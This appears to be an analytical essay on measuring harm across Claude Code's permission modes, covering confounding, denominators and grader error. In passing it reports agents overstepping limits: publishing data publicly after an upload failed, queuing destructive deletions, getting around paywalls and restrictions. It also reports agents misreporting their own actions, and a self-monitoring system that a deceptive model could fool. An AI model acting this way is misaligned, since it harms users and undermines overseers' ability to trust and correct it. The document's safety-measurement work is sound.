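The analyst can estimate the effect of staying in a mode by labeling sessions by starting mode and stopping the count of outcomes when the user leaves that mode. If the protocol includes the fallback as part of auto mode, a fallback does not count as leaving. Similarly, Hernán and Robins's example protocol for hormone therapy has women keep taking the hormones unless they develop certain illnesses, so a woman who stops because of one of those illnesses is still following her assigned treatment. People who leave for other reasons probably differ from those who stay, so the analyst needs adjustment methods that can handle changes of mode over time.

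### Why to follow users and not sessions

Harm per session is a fair measure only if the mode leaves the number and length of sessions unchanged. Auto mode probably changes both, because it lets Claude work for longer without interruption and makes it easier to run several tasks at once.

Longer sessions can make a mode look less safe than it is when harm is measured per session. Suppose 1,000 developers working under manual approval run 40,000 sessions in a month, of which 200 are harmful, a rate of 0.5%. In auto mode they do the same work in 10,000 sessions, each four times as long, and 200 are again harmful, so the rate rises to 2%.

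Running more sessions can have the opposite effect. If auto mode leads the same developers to run 60,000 sessions of the original length, with a harm rate of 0.4%, the rate is a fifth lower than before, but the number of harmful sessions rises by a fifth, to 240. Because the mode affects the number of sessions, dividing by that number hides part of the mode's effect.

Measuring harm per hour has a similar problem. Zhou, the Nuro engineer who runs several sessions in parallel, can fit several hours of agent work into one hour of his own, so the rate could be very different depending on whether the analyst counts his hours or the agents'.

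Measuring harm over a fixed period for each user, such as the 28 days in the protocol, avoids these problems, because the mode can change how much a person does in the period but not its length or the number of people who started. Harm per user then includes any added harm from extra work. Whether that added harm is acceptable depends on what the extra work achieves, so a study should report output per user next to harm per user. Harm per pull request would again mix two effects, because developers in auto mode might also split their work into smaller pull requests.

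The analyst should also keep users who stop using the product partway through the period. Removing someone who gave up Claude Code after losing a database would also remove the accident that made them leave. That person has no more Claude Code sessions in which harm could occur, so their harm count for the rest of the month is zero. A patient who disappears from a medical dataset, by contrast, may still have a heart attack that nobody records.

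## Find out who uses each mode, and for what work

To decide which differences between users to adjust for, an analyst needs to know why people use one mode rather than another. Developers seem to supervise an agent more closely when a mistake would be serious, so risky work tends to be done under manual approval, which makes auto mode look safer than it is. But people also tend to choose lighter oversight when they are experienced, in a hurry or working on a long task, and some of these factors make auto mode look less safe than it is.

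### What developers say about permission requests

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, 12 of whom used Claude Code, between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

The scope of a request and the agent's environment strongly affected what these people would allow. Of the 107, 98% were more likely to grant a request if it was read-only, 82% if the agent was working in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81% if the access had clear limits. Trust in the tool or vendor made 57% more willing to grant requests. But 77% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 56% said they would never give an agent administrator access.

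About 70% of respondents said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The 31% figure may be too low, because respondents ticked items on a list and may have skipped some that applied to them.

Time pressure had the opposite effect. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Haste therefore weakens oversight when people are probably more likely to make mistakes.

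Salerno and colleagues asked how people answer requests and supervise agents, not which mode they select. We can reasonably expect the same considerations to affect the choice of mode, and one interviewee described sometimes going straight to bypassing permissions. But the answers are self-reports from volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The study is better evidence of which factors matter than of how much each matters.

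Developers who discussed the new default online in August 2026 gave similar reasons. One lets the agent run unchecked at home on a separate computer, where the worst it can do is wipe that computer, but doesn't take the risk at work. Another skips all checks inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Some had reasons that had little to do with danger. One approves everything by hand to stop the agent from wasting money on features nobody asked for, but doesn't read the commands. These are only anecdotes, but they show that a person who uses manual approval may not be looking for harmful commands.

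### Experience and expertise

Usage logs show that people loosen their oversight as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

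Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, intervening when something goes wrong. If so, a session without approval prompts can still be closely supervised, and a low harm rate in such sessions may be due as much to the person watching as to the mode.

The curves have other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the rise may come from people taking a while to change the setting. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder work. The users with the most sessions may also differ from the rest. The curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. The study also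 predates auto mode, so its auto-approved sessions are closer to today's bypass mode.

It isn't obvious whether experienced users have more or fewer accidents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate the user's expertise in about 400,000 sessions. Among comparable tasks, 15% of sessions with novices and 28–33% of sessions with intermediate users and above reached verified success, meaning the user achieved their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. But each message from an expert set off about twelve agent actions, compared with five for a novice, and every extra action is another chance for something to go wrong. Success is also a poor measure of safety, since an agent can finish its task and still leak a password in the process.

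The ratings measure expertise at the particular task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. Years in the job and the number of past sessions are therefore poor measures of this expertise.

Complex work may also get less step-by-step oversight. Among agents that customers built on its public API, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. If Claude Code follows the same pattern, users choose auto mode disproportionately for the jobs with the most opportunities for error.

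### Confounding by indication

In medicine, the reason a doctor prescribes a treatment often also affects the outcome. Doctors give blood-pressure drugs to people with high blood pressure, so a simple comparison could show more strokes among people who take the drugs than among people who don't, even if the drugs prevent strokes. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication.

Anthropic recommends manual approval for dangerous work, such as high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Users who follow this advice put the sessions with the most potential for harm in the manual group, so the more closely they follow it, the worse manual approval looks in a raw comparison.

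The design of auto mode has the same effect on people who have never read the advice. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier by default blocks production deployments, database migrations, changes to DNS records (which direct internet traffic to a company's servers) and commands that tear down infrastructure. A developer who does this work all day would have to keep authorising specific actions, and may find manual approval easier.

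Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user authorises it. A user who wants the agent to do this has to leave auto mode, and any resulting harm may then count against manual approval.

Isolation causes a similar problem for comparisons with bypass mode. If people turn off checks mainly inside virtual machines that contain nothing valuable, bypass mode could have a low rate of serious harm because the agent has little to damage. That low rate wouldn't show that bypass mode is safe on a laptop that holds the keys to a company's servers.

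### Plans, early adopters and administrators

Some people use a mode because it is the only one available to them, or because someone else chose it for them. Anthropic offered the preview of auto mode first to customers on the Team plan. Developers had to enable it with a command-line option, and it was off by default in the desktop app, so the first users were people willing to try an unfinished feature. They may have been unusually skilled with agents, or unusually ambitious in what they asked agents to do, so their results could make auto mode look either safer or riskier than it would be for other users.

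Since the default changed, many people who use manual approval have chosen it deliberately, so comparisons from May and November 2026 may have different biases.

Administrators choose the mode for many employees. Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its staff. The starting mode there depends little on individual preference but may depend heavily on the company's characteristics, such as its security practices and the kind of data it holds. By contrast, organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise. A leak of patient records would be serious, so this default probably adds high-stakes sessions to the manual group.

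Auto mode doesn't support older models such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so any extra mistakes those models make in manual sessions will count against manual approval.

The work also changes over time. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%. If auto mode sessions come mostly from later months than manual ones, a comparison of the two modes will also reflect this change in the work.

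### Manual sessions differ from one another

A session labelled "manual" can involve anything from careful review of every command to almost no review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and nearly all of them had a broad one. Of all active command-line users, 5% had a rule covering every shell command, and another 43% had one covering an interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly everything a shell can.

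Suppose a developer using manual approval has a rule that lets Python scripts run without a prompt. The developer asks the agent to tidy up a project, and the agent deletes `old-reports` with a one-line Python script. The log records a harmful session under manual approval, although the developer never had a chance to refuse the deletion.

Anthropic adds that the share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, it would have risen by eight or nine points during May and June, the two months of the company's harm comparison. Manual approval, as people used it, was therefore becoming less strict during the comparison.

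Allow-rules also affect who would benefit from switching to auto mode, because auto mode suspends the broad ones. A user with a broad rule goes from almost no review to review by the classifier, while a user without one replaces their own judgement with the classifier's. A study should report the two groups separately, since auto mode could easily help the first and harm the second.

Even users without broad rules differ in how carefully they read requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default.

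Logs can show how much of a manual session the user had a chance to review. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a guide for organisations that collect their own Claude Code records, describes a `source` field attached to each permission decision. The value `config` means that a setting determined the decision without a prompt. For each manual session, an analyst can therefore calculate the share of shell commands that ran because of a setting. Harmless read-only commands never need a prompt, so the calculation should leave them out.

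### How the task mix can reverse a comparison

As an earlier example showed, a mode that is worse in both routine and production work can still look safer overall. In the invented figures below, auto mode causes 50% more harm than manual approval in each kind of work, but it looks safer overall because developers use it for much less production work.

| Mode | Share of sessions that are production work | Harms per 10,000 routine sessions | Harms per 10,000 production sessions | Harms per 10,000 sessions overall |
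|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 40% | 2 | 40 | 17.2 |
| Auto mode | 10% | 3 | 60 | 8.7 |

The overall rate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 40 = 17.2 for manual approval and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 8.7 for auto mode. Auto mode looks about twice as safe overall, even though its rate is higher for each kind of work. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Auto mode looks safer here because production sessions account for 93% of the harm under manual approval. The overall rates therefore mostly measure how much production work each mode receives, and hardly reflect the quality of the review. A smaller difference in task mix could have the same effect. With production work at 40% of manual sessions, auto mode looks safer whenever production work makes up less than about 25% of its own sessions.

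Recomputing both rates on the same mix of tasks would rank the modes correctly if the analyst can tell which sessions are production work. Broad categories may not be enough. "Operating software", for example, includes both deploying a payment system and watching a dashboard. If developers use manual approval for the first and auto mode for the second, the same bias will reappear within the category.

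Task mix can also hide a benefit of auto mode. Suppose auto mode reduces harm by a quarter, from 4 to 3 per 10,000 sessions in short tasks and from 20 to 15 in long ones. If long tasks make up 10% of manual sessions and 60% of auto mode sessions, the overall rates are 5.6 for manual approval and 10.2 for auto mode. A company that looked only at these overall rates might withdraw auto mode, even though it is safer for both short and long tasks.

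### What the logs can reveal

The table lists the main confounders, the likely direction of each bias in a comparison of auto mode with manual approval, and where an analyst might find evidence of it. The directions are my best guesses from the evidence above, and an analyst should check them against the data. Most of the field names come from Anthropic's monitoring guide.

| Confounder | Likely bias | Where to look |
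|---|---|---|
| Production or other sensitive work | Auto mode looks safer, because this work goes to manual approval | `vcs.repository.name`, and the text of the first `prompt` |
| Isolated environment | Auto mode looks safer, if people relax oversight where damage stays contained | No standard field; an organisation can add its own label |
| Long or complex tasks | Auto mode looks less safe, because it receives more of them | The text of the first `prompt` |
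| Experience with the agent | Either direction: more skill, but harder jobs | Number of earlier sessions for each `user.account_uuid` |
| Time pressure | Auto mode looks less safe, if hurried people avoid prompts | No field |
| Older models | Auto mode looks safer, because they can't run in it | `model` |
| Early adoption and plan | Either direction | `organization.id` matched to subscription records |
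| Administrator settings | Auto mode looks safer, if organisations with sensitive data require manual approval | `organization.id` matched to the organisation's settings |
| Calendar time | Auto mode looks safer, if its use grew while models improved | `event.timestamp` and `app.version` |

The analyst also needs to know which mode was in use. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, its agent for general office work, lists fields that record the permission mode and the classifier's verdict alongside each decision.

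These measures should describe the session as it stood before the mode could affect it. Auto mode encourages the agent to keep going, so it can increase the number of commands. Using that number to adjust for task length would remove part of the mode's effect. A record of deployment commands can also depend on the mode, because the classifier may have stopped the agent from deploying. So can a model's rating of the user's expertise, if it draws on how often the user corrected the agent, because a user who sees every command has more chances to correct it. The repository and the first request are safer sources for these measures.

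Several of these fields are off by default, including the text of prompts, the product version and the identity of the repository. Anthropic's telemetry discards repository details, which go only to the customer's own systems. A customer may therefore know which sessions touched its payment system but have too few serious accidents to compare the modes. Anthropic has far more sessions, but would have to infer how much was at stake from transcripts, where it has permission to read them.

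Even detailed logs can't show that a user has a deadline, or that the files in a project are disposable copies. A company could ask a small random sample of users about such things at the start of a session. The answers would be imperfect, but they would show whether the two groups differ in ways the logs don't capture.

### The Tesla Autopilot comparison

Tesla drivers also choose between modes with different amounts of automation. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. From 2018, Tesla published the average distance between crashes each quarter, both with Autopilot engaged and with only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. In the eleven reports from mid-2018 to early 2021, the crash rate per mile was on average 43% lower with Autopilot.

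Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, asked how much of this gap came from where people used Autopilot. A study of instrumented cars had found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, compared with 30% of miles driven without Autopilot. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In a large national study of ordinary drivers, the crash rate per mile was 2.01 times as high off freeways as on them.

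These numbers are enough for an adjustment. In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's reports implied 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If f is the rate on freeways, then

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9,

so f is about 22.3, and the rate on other roads is about 44.9. In the national study, freeways accounted for 28% of miles. With that mix of roads, Autopilot's rate would be 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or about 38.6. The same calculation for driving without Autopilot changes its rate only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because its mix of roads was already close to the national one. Autopilot's advantage for that quarter falls from 51% to 22%.

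After adjustment, Autopilot's average advantage over all eleven quarters fell from 43% to 10%. Autopilot had the higher adjusted crash rate in the second and fourth quarters of 2019.

Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers in the United States, and drivers under 25 crash far more often than most others. Giving Teslas the national mix of ages would raise their reported crash rates by about 11%. This affects the comparison between Teslas and other cars, but not the one between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall had only one age profile for all owners and applied it to both modes. Age would confound the second comparison if, say, older owners used Autopilot more, but the ages of the drivers in Tesla's crash data are unknown.

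The 10% figure is a rough estimate because the road shares come from 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, driven mostly around Boston, and the ratio of 2.01 comes from other vehicles several years earlier. Goodall (2023) reports in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* that Tesla also revised its past figures in January 2022 to fit new categories. Still, this rough adjustment for a single confounder removed most of the apparent benefit.

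Road type also doesn't account for when drivers take over. People often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare to leave a freeway, when crashes are more likely. Tesla attributed a crash to Autopilot if the driver had switched it off less than five seconds before impact, but if the driver took over earlier, that riskier driving counted as manual. Similarly, if a developer switches to manual approval just before a deployment, the riskier work counts toward manual approval.

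Later research on self-driving cars built some of this matching into the comparison from the start. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, compares Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road and in the same places.

Even with roads and drivers matched, Goodall could not have compared Teslas directly with the general public, because Tesla and the national study classified crashes differently. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, which it said covered nearly any crash at about 12 miles per hour or more. The national study sorted crashes by injury, estimated damage and force of impact, and Goodall could not establish which of its categories matched Tesla's definition.

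## Count harm the same way in every mode

A comparison of oversight modes can run into the problem Goodall had with crash definitions even within a single product, because each mode leaves different evidence. Manual approval records clicks, auto mode records blocks, and bypass mode records neither. Unless the analyst defines harm independently of these records, the same event may count as harm in one mode but not in another.

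### Four labels for each event

A single yes-or-no label for harm hides several separate judgements. An analyst can avoid this by giving each event four labels.

Severity is how bad the effects would be if the action ran. Reversibility is how easily someone could undo them. Anthropic's grading scale combined the two, but separate labels are more useful because the mode can affect reversibility. A developer who is watching can restore a deleted file within a minute, but by the end of an overnight run the agent may have built hours of work on top of the mistake. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where they could tell whether the user recovered, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss.

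An action is authorised if the user's own messages before it covered both the action and its effects. Zhong and colleagues applied a similar test when they excluded reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destruction.

The last label is the outcome, which is whether the action was stopped, ran without causing damage, or ran and caused damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows why the middle category is necessary. In one case Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in others it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. These cases had minimal real-world impact, so counting only damage would leave them out, even though the same behaviour on another website could have been serious.

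The table applies these labels to the earlier example, in which a developer asks Claude Code to tidy up a project and the agent tries to delete `old-reports`.

| Mode and decision | Did the request cover the deletion? | What the log records | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval; the developer approves without reading | No | An approval | Yes |
| Manual approval; the developer declines | No | A refusal | No |
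| Auto mode; the classifier blocks it | No | A block | No |
| Auto mode; the classifier allows it | No | A pass | Yes |
| Bypass mode | No | No decision | Yes |

The agent does the same thing in every row, so severity and authorisation should stay the same and only the outcome should differ.

The analyst also needs a rule for counting events. If a faulty script deletes 500 database rows in 500 separate commands, that should normally count as one event, because one mistake caused all the deletions. Otherwise, a mode that lets the agent run longer before anyone intervenes would gain hundreds of events from a single error. The severity label should reflect the number of rows deleted.

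### How the mode can change the label

An approval click is weak evidence of consent when the prompt doesn't reveal the action's effects. If a grader, whether a person or a model, treats such a click as authorisation, manual approval will look safer than it is. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 reports. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

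A grader could also make the opposite mistake if the transcript contains the conversation but not the clicks. The grader could treat an action that the developer carefully read and approved as one that the agent took alone, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. Recording the click separately from the authorisation label avoids both mistakes and lets the analyst report approved but unrequested actions as their own category.

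Auto mode has a different problem, because a grader built on a similar model to the classifier may miss the same dangerous actions. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had missed and found that, in most cases, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user might have said "clean up the PR" without mentioning a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared code branch.

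Suppose that 100 sessions in each mode contain serious unintended harm (the numbers are invented). The grader recognises 90 of the manual approval sessions but only 60 of the auto mode ones, because the auto mode actions got past a classifier that makes the same mistakes about consent as the grader. Manual approval then looks 1.5 times as harmful as auto mode, although the two modes are equally safe.

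### What to do with blocked actions

A blocked action does no damage but shows what the agent attempted. In its announcement, Anthropic described two internal sessions in which the classifier stopped Claude. In one, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, it queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs using hundreds of GPUs.

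If a company counts blocked attempts as harm, it blames auto mode for accidents that the mode prevented. If it ignores them, it can't tell whether auto mode had little damage because the classifier worked or because the agent rarely tried anything dangerous. Counting attempts and damage separately in every mode avoids both problems. The share of dangerous attempts that end in damage measures how well the review works, while the number of attempts depends on the agent and its tasks.

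The number of blocked actions is a poor measure of how many dangerous actions an agent attempted. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless tool calls and missed 17% of dangerous ones. If 10 tool calls in 10,000 were dangerous, it would block about 8 of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. Refusals under manual approval are just as ambiguous, since people also decline actions that are merely slow or unnecessary. The analyst therefore has to grade blocked and refused actions on the same scale as those that ran. Several attempts at the same goal should count as one, because a blocked agent often tries another route, while in bypass mode its first attempt would have succeeded.

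### How each source of data depends on the mode

Most companies can't have people read every session, so they rely on other signs of harm. Each of these signs reveals a larger share of the harm in some modes than in others.

| Source | How the mode can affect it |
|---|---|
| Automated flags | Blocks or long sessions may trigger more flags; weaker models may produce worse ones |
| Model-graded transcripts | Clicks, blocks and the length of the transcript can influence the grade |
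| User complaints | People who are watching notice more, and notice sooner |
| Public incident reports | A dramatic accident with no checks on is more likely to attract attention |
| System records, such as backups and audit logs | The record of a deletion is the same in every mode, but some harms leave no record |

System records depend least on the mode, because a database logs a deletion whoever approved it. But the theft of a password may leave no trace on the developer's machine. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the usual version-control system, misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. The agent can also delete Git's history. The researchers built a filesystem called YoloFS that records every change an agent makes and holds it until the user accepts it. This record would be much more complete, but YoloFS could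 not measure harm neutrally, because holding back changes also prevents some of the damage.

The agent's own account is not enough to count harm. In 68% of the reports where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of events. A grader who reads only the agent's closing summary would miss many of these cases, especially in sessions where no user corrected the agent.

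### When nobody is there to object

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. Using a language model, they found 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer then corrected the agent or pushed back in the conversation.

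This rule makes sense for studying how people and agents work together, and it prevents the model from inventing complaints the developer never had. But it means that a failure enters the data only if someone notices it and writes about it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers silently fix some errors themselves, and that some types of failure are missed more often than others.

If safety is measured by how often users push back, any mode in which people watch less would look safer. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 50 of every 1,000 sessions in each of two modes. Developers who approve each step object to 40 of these mistakes, while developers who return to a finished job object to 15. Counting only objections, these invented figures give failure rates of 4% and 1.5%, although the actual rate is 5% in both modes.

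This could explain a pattern in the study, which compares agents inside code editors with agents on the command line, where developers tend to delegate broader tasks. Command-line sessions had 0.051 recorded failures per turn, compared with 0.132 in editors. But when command-line failures damaged something, 7.8% of the damage reached external systems, compared with 1.6% in editors. The command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes, or their users may have noticed fewer. Tang and colleagues warn that the agents and tasks also differed between the two settings, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

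A complaint may also appear under a different mode from the one in which the harm occurred. If an agent deletes a file overnight in auto mode and the developer discovers it two days later, the developer may complain in a new session under manual approval. The analyst should trace the harm back to the session and mode in which the agent acted, and allow every session the same length of time for problems to surface. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, among users whose awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% were still unaware of it when a security researcher reported the problem. Those figures probably overstate how quickly people notice, because harm that nobody discovers produces no report.

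### What public reports can show without a denominator

The 290 reports cover February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub's issue tracker, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of software vulnerabilities. Zhong and colleagues sorted them into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not demonstrably harmed anyone.

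Reports like these are good evidence about how harm happens. They show, for example, that an agent can use a shell command to delete a file after the product has blocked its built-in delete tool, and that 42% of the incidents and attacks reached beyond the project directory. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. The reports can also supply test cases for a grader, including cases for kinds of harm that a company's own pipeline never flags.

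These reports can't show how often harm happens, because nobody knows how many sessions people ran in total. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but Claude Code may have had more sessions, or its users may have been more inclined to file issues on GitHub.

Comparing accident counts from one source with usage figures from another can mislead. In 80 of the 290 reports (28%), one cause was that the user had let the agent run without approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Comparing these figures would make running without checks look hardly more dangerous than running with them. But the 28% covers thirteen products over two years and includes weaknesses that harmed nobody, while the 25% covers one product in the summer of 2026. The comparison also assumes that people report accidents equally often in every mode. If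 users who had switched off the checks blamed themselves and reported only half as often as others, the true ratio of their accidents to everyone else's would be twice the ratio in the reports.

### How much a real flagging system catches

Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's own flagging systems, in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation immediately after each response. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude returns a compact verdict that includes the kind of harm and a priority score for human review. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

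These percentages measure sensitivity, the share of true cases a system catches, but only relative to the stronger classifier. If that classifier caught 80% of all real cases, and self-assessment caught none of the others, self-assessment's true sensitivity would be about 62%. The system also looks mainly for harmful requests by users, such as help with fraud, rather than harm the agent caused without being asked, and it could be much less sensitive to the latter. Anthropic may not have used this system to compare modes.

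The results still show how flags can depend on the mode. Because the model that held the conversation also assesses it, stronger models assess conversations better. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the technique, sensitivity rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at the same false-positive rate. Auto mode doesn't support some older models. If those models also assess themselves poorly, a company relying on this method would miss more harm in manual sessions, which would make manual approval look safer than it is.

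Sensitivity also differs by priority. A system that catches 78% of all cases but 94% of the worst will undercount harm more in a mode that mostly produces moderate harm than in one that mostly produces severe harm.

When harm is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. If 0.1% of a million sessions are harmful, a system with 94% sensitivity would correctly flag 940 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 9% of the flagged sessions would contain harm. A company therefore has to grade flagged sessions again before counting them, and that second grading also has errors.

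凤凰网 adds that self-assessment has caught some agents acting beyond what their users authorised, but that it inherits the blind spots of the stronger model that trained it. A model that had learned to deceive its users could also assess itself falsely. A comparison of modes should therefore not rely on self-assessment alone for its outcome data.

### Sessions, actions or users

Once the analyst has counted the harms, the choice of denominator can still change which mode looks safer. In an invented example, 1,000 developers work in each mode for 28 days, with the same tasks available to them. Under manual approval they run 10,000 sessions of 40 actions each, with 20 harmful events. In auto mode they run 4,000 sessions of 200 actions each, with 24 harmful events.

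| Harmful events | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 sessions | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Per 100,000 actions | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Per 1,000 users over 28 days | 20 | 24 |

For the same events, auto mode has three times as much harm per session, 40% less per action and 20% more per user, and all three figures are correct.

Harm per session mostly reflects length here, since an auto mode session contains five times as many actions. Harm per action is useful to engineers who want to know how risky each step is, but adding harmless steps lowers it. If auto mode led the agent to run its tests twice as often, harm per action would fall even if the number of accidents stayed the same. The number of actions can also depend on whether an agent puts ten commands into one script or runs them one at a time. Counting only reviewed actions would give a very different rate for Codex, where most actions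 stay inside the sandbox and never reach a reviewer.

For judging a default, harm per user over a fixed period remains the best choice, reported next to output per user.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Sensitivity is one half of a grader's accuracy. The other is specificity, the share of harmless sessions that the grader correctly marks as harmless. Let p be the true share of sessions with harm. The grader marks a session as harmful either because it is harmful and the grader catches it, or because it is harmless and the grader makes a mistake:

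observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only if the grader is better than chance, which keeps the denominator above zero.

Here is an invented example. Serious unintended harm occurs in 0.1% of sessions in both modes, and the grader's sensitivity is 90% in both. Its specificity is 99.5% for manual approval and 99.0% for auto mode, perhaps because longer transcripts offer more chances for a false alarm. The observed rates are then

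- manual approval: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.5% × 99.9% ≈ 0.59%
- auto mode: 0.9 × 0.1% + 1.0% × 99.9% ≈ 1.09%.

Auto mode looks almost twice as harmful, although the modes are equally safe. The grader is right about at least 99% of harmless sessions, but these sessions are so common that its few mistakes outnumber the real cases. Applying the formula with each mode's own specificity gives 0.1% for both. Using one average specificity for both modes would leave the false difference in place.

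The same problem could affect Anthropic's figures of 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, which came from a model grader. If 2% of flagged sessions in each mode had contained serious unintended harm and the grader had caught 90% of those sessions, false-positive rates of 4.6% for manual approval and 0.6% for auto mode would have produced these figures. No evidence suggests that the grader was this uneven. The real gap could also be larger, if the grader missed harm in manual sessions because users had approved the actions. Anthropic reports no error rates for the grader in either mode.

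Tang and colleagues did publish such checks. Two experts agreed with the pipeline on 93% of a sample of the episodes it kept. But the model's ratings of how severe the damage was matched the experts' final judgement only 64% of the time, and the experts had at first agreed with each other in just 71% of cases. The model had put about 90% of all episodes in one category, lost effort or trust without damage to any system. If the checked sample had the same mix, at least a quarter of the ratings in that category must have been wrong to bring overall accuracy down to 64%. Some of these may have been episodes where the log couldn't show whether damage occurred, rather than serious damage that the model missed. Even so, a comparison of modes that depends on a severity cut-off needs a more accurate grader.

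### When the error rates are themselves uncertain

The correction is unreliable when harm is rare, because nobody knows the grader's specificity exactly. Suppose experts check 1,000 harmless manual sessions and find that the grader wrongly marked 5 of them as harmful. Their estimate of specificity is 99.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. With an observed rate of 0.59%, the corrected harm rate could range from zero to about 0.48%, nearly five times the true rate.

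*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to language-model judges and calculates confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the sessions it graded. It also gives a method for dividing a limited number of human checks between true cases and harmless ones.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over all sessions and subtracts its average error in a random sample that people have also graded. It doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the judge marks 1.09% of all auto mode sessions as harmful, and its rate in the sample is 1.0 percentage point higher than the human rate, the corrected estimate is 0.09%. The sample has to come from the same mode and period, and any systematic error in the human grades carries over into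 the estimate.

When harms are rare, it is often simpler for people to reread every session that the grader marks as harmful. In 10,000 sessions per mode, the grader in the example above would mark about 59 manual sessions and 109 auto mode sessions. Each set would contain about 9 harmful sessions, and careful readers could discard the rest. Tang and colleagues used a model to do a second pass for the same purpose, and it discarded 46% of the episodes extracted in the first. Rereading the marked sessions doesn't find the harmful ones that the grader missed, so the analyst also has to look for these among the sessions it marked as harmless.

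### A procedure for grading sessions

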